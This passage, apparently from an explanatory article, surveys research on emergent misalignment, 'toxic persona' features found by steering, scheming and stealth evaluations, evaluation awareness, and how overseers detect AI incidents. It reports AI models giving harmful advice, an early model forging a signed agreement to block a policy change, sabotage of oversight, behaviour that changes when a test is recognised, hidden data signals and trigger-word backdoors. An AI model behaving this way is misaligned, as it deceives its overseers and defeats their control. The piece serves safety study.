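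Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned like this, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. This fits the idea that training selects a character and matches what happened when Anthropic trained Claude to cheat with and without permission.

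The test counts only openly harmful answers. A stronger model that portrayed a discreet villain would score lower, and the test couldn't distinguish it from an honest assistant. So the higher rate in GPT-4.1 might suggest, but doesn't show, that stronger models make more visible villains.

### Finding the character inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the villain's traces inside GPT-4o. At each layer, a model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates this list as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary:

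*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, each *a* is how active that feature is, and most of the *a*'s are zero for any piece of text. To see what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that activate it most. The second network learned a dictionary of about 2.1 million features for GPT-4o from part of that model's pretraining data.

The search had three stages. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, then gave the original and retrained models 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen and kept about 1,000. Next they tested whether each feature affected behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's internal numbers:

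*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. The researchers chose values of α that left at most 10 per cent of the answers incoherent. They then read the texts that activated the ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment.

The strongest of the ten features responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice. The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in this experiment. This result supports all three reasons Marks and colleagues give, since the villain was a recognisable type, it came from pretraining,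 and its feature was active while the model answered.

Once the researchers found the villain, they could easily suppress it. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on fewer than 200 examples of secure code removed almost all of the misalignment, and training it on correct health advice worked nearly as well. They claim this only for emergent misalignment, and some other bad behaviours didn't return fully to normal.

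Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, found directions in models' internal activity for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Marks and colleagues report that adding such a direction produces the trait, and that prompts and training data shift models along the same directions. An auditor could therefore measure one direction to watch for changes from either prompts or further training. Chen and colleagues also divided the direction for evil into finer features, such as insults and psychological manipulation, which respond to examples of those things in pretraining text.

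Newer work extends the method to models that anyone can download. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four such models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on harmful advice about medicine, law or security. They also trained copies on good advice in the same fields, so that they could subtract changes that came merely from learning about the subject. For example, if a feature's average activity was 1.4 in the model trained on harmful advice and 0.9 in the one trained on good advice, they counted a shift of 0.5.

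Harmful training produced misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, depending on the model and subject, while good training almost never did. Steering a single feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B raised the rate to 62 per cent, higher than any of the harmful training did. Weakening a feature in another model, Gemma 2 9B, lowered the rate to about 1 per cent. The researchers also steered 50 randomly chosen features in each of three models to test whether steering any feature would cause misalignment, and found that it hardly ever produced coherent misalignment.

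Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the features' origins. The documents that activated the features most were often about villains, domination and harmful agency, which again suggests that the material for the villain came from the web. Training on those documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers that another model had written from the same content did. Training on text about villains may therefore give a model the character without making the Assistant adopt it.

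Auditors may also need to look for features that have become weaker. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to Wang and colleagues' work, describes features that seem to protect against bad behaviour. Strengthening them helps to restore a misaligned model, but many have little power to push a model towards misalignment. Auditors who looked only for signs of a villain could miss the loss of these protective features.

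### Were these villains caught because they were crude?

When someone asked a GPT-4o model retrained on incorrect car maintenance advice for ten ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced answers in the style of what Wang and colleagues call a "comically evil" character. These answers are easier to recognize as harmful than what Madoff told his clients, because he hid his fraud.

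Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse harm without a goal, so the misaligned models weren't schemers with a goal to hide. Catching them is useful evidence that researchers can find a bad character, but it doesn't show that they can find a hidden plan.

Wang and colleagues also explain why their search was fairly easy. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, had questions that brought it out, and had a grading program that could recognise it. They compared a model before and after brief training on a narrow subject, so the villain was likely to be one of the biggest changes. In a real audit, auditors may have to find an unknown problem after months of varied training, when much else has changed too.

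When the researchers ignored the 44 questions and looked only at activity on the training examples, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features with the largest increases. An auditor who read about all 100 might have noticed them, but would still have needed a test for the harm to work out which ones caused it.

That choice can be difficult. In Vetter and colleagues' models, most of the 200 features that had risen most had no obvious connection with misalignment, and how much a feature had risen didn't predict how strongly it affected behaviour. The researchers read feature descriptions and selected about 30 candidates in each model with themes such as manipulation, mockery and attempts to remove a model's restrictions. About a fifth of the candidates caused misalignment when strengthened. This method is an efficient way to find villains whose features look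 villainous, but it could miss one whose features look like ordinary professional competence.

Some evidence suggests that the tools can also detect less obvious misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks. It scored 0 per cent on their main misalignment test, although it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Inside the model, the toxic persona feature was more active than before, a warning sign that did not show up in its answers to the test's 44 questions.

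The toxic persona feature also worked as an early warning when only part of the training data was bad. With 6,000 training examples in total, misaligned answers appeared once about 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, or 75 per cent of the code was insecure. The feature was already clearly more active when 5 per cent of the examples, or 300, were bad. An auditor watching it could have stopped the training before misaligned answers appeared in the test.

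Subtle training data doesn't necessarily produce a subtle villain. Vetter and colleagues trained models on harmful advice from a dataset whose makers had filtered out anything overtly harmful, but the models still gave plainly misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues even found slightly more misalignment after training on subtle errors than on obvious ones. Both experiments, though, counted only bad behaviour that a grading model considered clear. Vetter and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment, so an answer that scored 45 because it slanted the facts slightly would not count as misaligned.

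Some problems in a language model are hard to detect by inspecting its training data or testing its behaviour. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes training a model on sequences of numbers generated by a misaligned model. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and the new model could still become misaligned. Anyone who inspected the training data would have seen only numbers. Betley and colleagues also found that a model can behave well until a particular word appears in a request, so a thousand tests without that word could all fail to reveal the problem.

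A model could also deceive when none of its characters is lying. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to portray Alice lying, which a probe for deception might detect. Or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know who won, so the probe would find an honest character, even though the system as a whole was withholding the information. The example shows why the argument for audits depends on personas being the source of the deception.

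### When the motive is familiar but the act is hidden

An auditor who understands resentment perfectly may still overlook an invoice that a resentful clerk has forged. The persona selection model does not limit a villain's skill at hiding to human levels, so the three reasons for optimism apply mainly to audits that look inside the model. They are much less reassuring for an overseer who sees only the finished work.

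Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has measured how often models scheme when doing so would help them reach a goal. In *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, it repeated tests from December 2024 on newer models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Some prompts told the model that nothing mattered except its goal, and others simply stated the goal. More capable models schemed more on average with both kinds of prompt, but the results varied widely, and some newer models schemed more than their predecessors on one task and less on another.

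An early version of Claude Opus 4 fabricated a legally binding agreement with forged signatures to try to stop a company from changing its policy. Apollo Research considers this more determined than anything it had seen from earlier models, but says the plan would probably have failed even in the simple test environment. The version Anthropic released schemed about half as often as the early one when the prompt only stated a goal, but about equally often when the prompt strongly urged the model to pursue it. Further training can therefore make a model less willing to scheme, though it didn't do so reliably in these tests.

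These results make it hard to tell whether newer models are better at scheming. Apollo Research points out that if one model schemes in 70 per cent of runs and another in 30 per cent, the second may be just as capable of scheming but less prone to it. The score also counts only scheming that somebody recognised, so a model that learned to scheme more discreetly could appear to scheme less.

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues tested ability separately by openly telling models to act covertly. Five challenges measured stealth, and eleven measured situational awareness, a model's ability to understand its own circumstances and use that knowledge. No model passed more than two stealth challenges or three situational awareness challenges. The researchers proposed that a model could not cause severe harm by scheming if it passed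 fewer than four stealth challenges or fewer than nine situational awareness challenges.

In one stealth challenge, the best model succeeded in 16 per cent of attempts and people in 56 per cent. In another, the best model scored 65 out of 100 and the best people averaged 76. But in a third, models did at least as well as human researchers at secretly steering a hiring decision towards the weaker candidate. Without an assistant, or with a neutral one, 97 per cent of participants chose the better candidate. With Gemini 2.5 Flash working against them, 45 per cent chose the wrong one and didn't become suspicious, compared with 32 per cent when a human researcher played the saboteur, though this difference could be due to chance. Phuong and colleagues attribute the models' success mostly to how easily people are swayed under time pressure, and say the models still made blatant mistakes.

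A low score doesn't rule out occasional success. Several models failed one challenge in all 50 attempts, but the researchers calculate that their true success rate could be as high as 7 per cent. A model with that rate would fail all 50 attempts in about one of every 38 runs of the experiment. The human comparisons are even less certain, since two challenges had only five human participants each. The models tested were Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others from 2025 or earlier, so their low scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

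Phuong and colleagues justify their limit with a version of the detectability claim. They argue that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need skill near the top of the human range. Sabotaging a whole company is harder than stealing from one, but the human record on fraud suggests that they are too confident in ordinary oversight. They acknowledge that models may differ from employees in ways that change how much skill is needed. Detection may also be easier in practice than in their tests, because real overseers can often read a model's reasoning and the test monitors couldn't.

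### Tests that a model recognises

A suspect who knows that the police are watching will probably behave. Models can also work out that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research found that some models noticed implausible dates or file sizes in its scenarios, so it had to correct them. In its repeated tests, models wrote that they were being tested and took this into account in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. That count excludes any model that recognised the test without writing so, as well as OpenAI's o-series models, whose full reasoning isn't public.

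A later result is more worrying. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during one OpenAI training run. The two figures come from a single run, and a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. Still, a simple calculation shows what could happen if it did. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *p* when it thinks the situation is real, recognises a share *a* of the tests, and behaves perfectly in those. The auditor then measures

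measured rate = (1 − *a*) × *p*

If *p* is 10 per cent and *a* is 20.6 per cent, the auditor measures 7.9 per cent and would notice a problem. If *a* rises to 99 per cent, the measured rate falls to 0.1 per cent, while the real rate is still 10 per cent. More reruns wouldn't help much, because they would only measure the 0.1 per cent more precisely. More realistic tests would help, and so might a probe that detects when a model thinks it is in a test.

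Written reasoning could also become less useful. In its account of the toxic persona research, OpenAI said that reading models' reasoning helps in understanding their behaviour, but warned that this might not last. In September 2026 it said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. Marks and colleagues aren't sure whether the persona view predicts that reasoning will stay readable. A model should keep writing in a way that people can follow if it treats its reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts, but it has less reason to if it treats the reasoning as a private calculation for producing the Assistant's answers.

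These worries help explain why some safety researchers don't count the villains caught so far as much of a success. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many methods to break down when they are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks problems are especially likely as systems pass the human level, because they then have many more ways to hide what they do. The evidence on pooled knowledge and reinforcement learning gives little reason to count on the competence claim, which implies that models would never reach that point.

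### From the event to its discovery and disclosure

Overseers choose when to run an audit, but a real incident may go unnoticed for some time. It is easy to confuse when the incident happened, when somebody discovered it and when the public heard about it. Suppose an agent breaks into a company's network in January, and the developer discovers this in February and announces it in June. The agent escaped notice for one month, though a newspaper reader might think it was five. During the other four, the developer may have been repairing its systems, consulting lawyers or trying to avoid questions.

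How soon villains are caught also depends on who is looking. Hugging Face shut out its attackers a week before OpenAI learned that they were its own agents. OpenAI had full access to the agents' reasoning and messages, which are supposed to make models easier to catch than people, but such records help only if a person or program examines them in time.

The agents acted without authorisation, but nobody has shown that they were scheming. They discussed their plans in writing where OpenAI could read them, and a villain that wanted to stay hidden might take longer to discover. The incident is therefore a better test of how quickly an organisation responds to evidence in its own files than of how well it can uncover careful deception.

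Known incidents, like known frauds, also make detection look faster than it is. Suppose ten incidents happen on 1 July, and overseers find six within a week but take a year to find the other four. Someone who studies the known cases in October will see only six and conclude that overseers always notice within a week. Waiting a year would correct that mistake, but the known cases would still leave out any incidents that are never discovered.

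Stored transcripts give developers one way to estimate how much misconduct their monitors miss. Dyck and colleagues needed the Andersen scandal to estimate how much corporate fraud people miss. A developer can instead run a better monitor over last year's transcripts, which an employer can't do with conversations that nobody recorded. If the old monitor found 10 incidents and the new one finds those and 20 more, the old one caught at most a third. The new total is a minimum, because it leaves out any incidents that both monitors missed.
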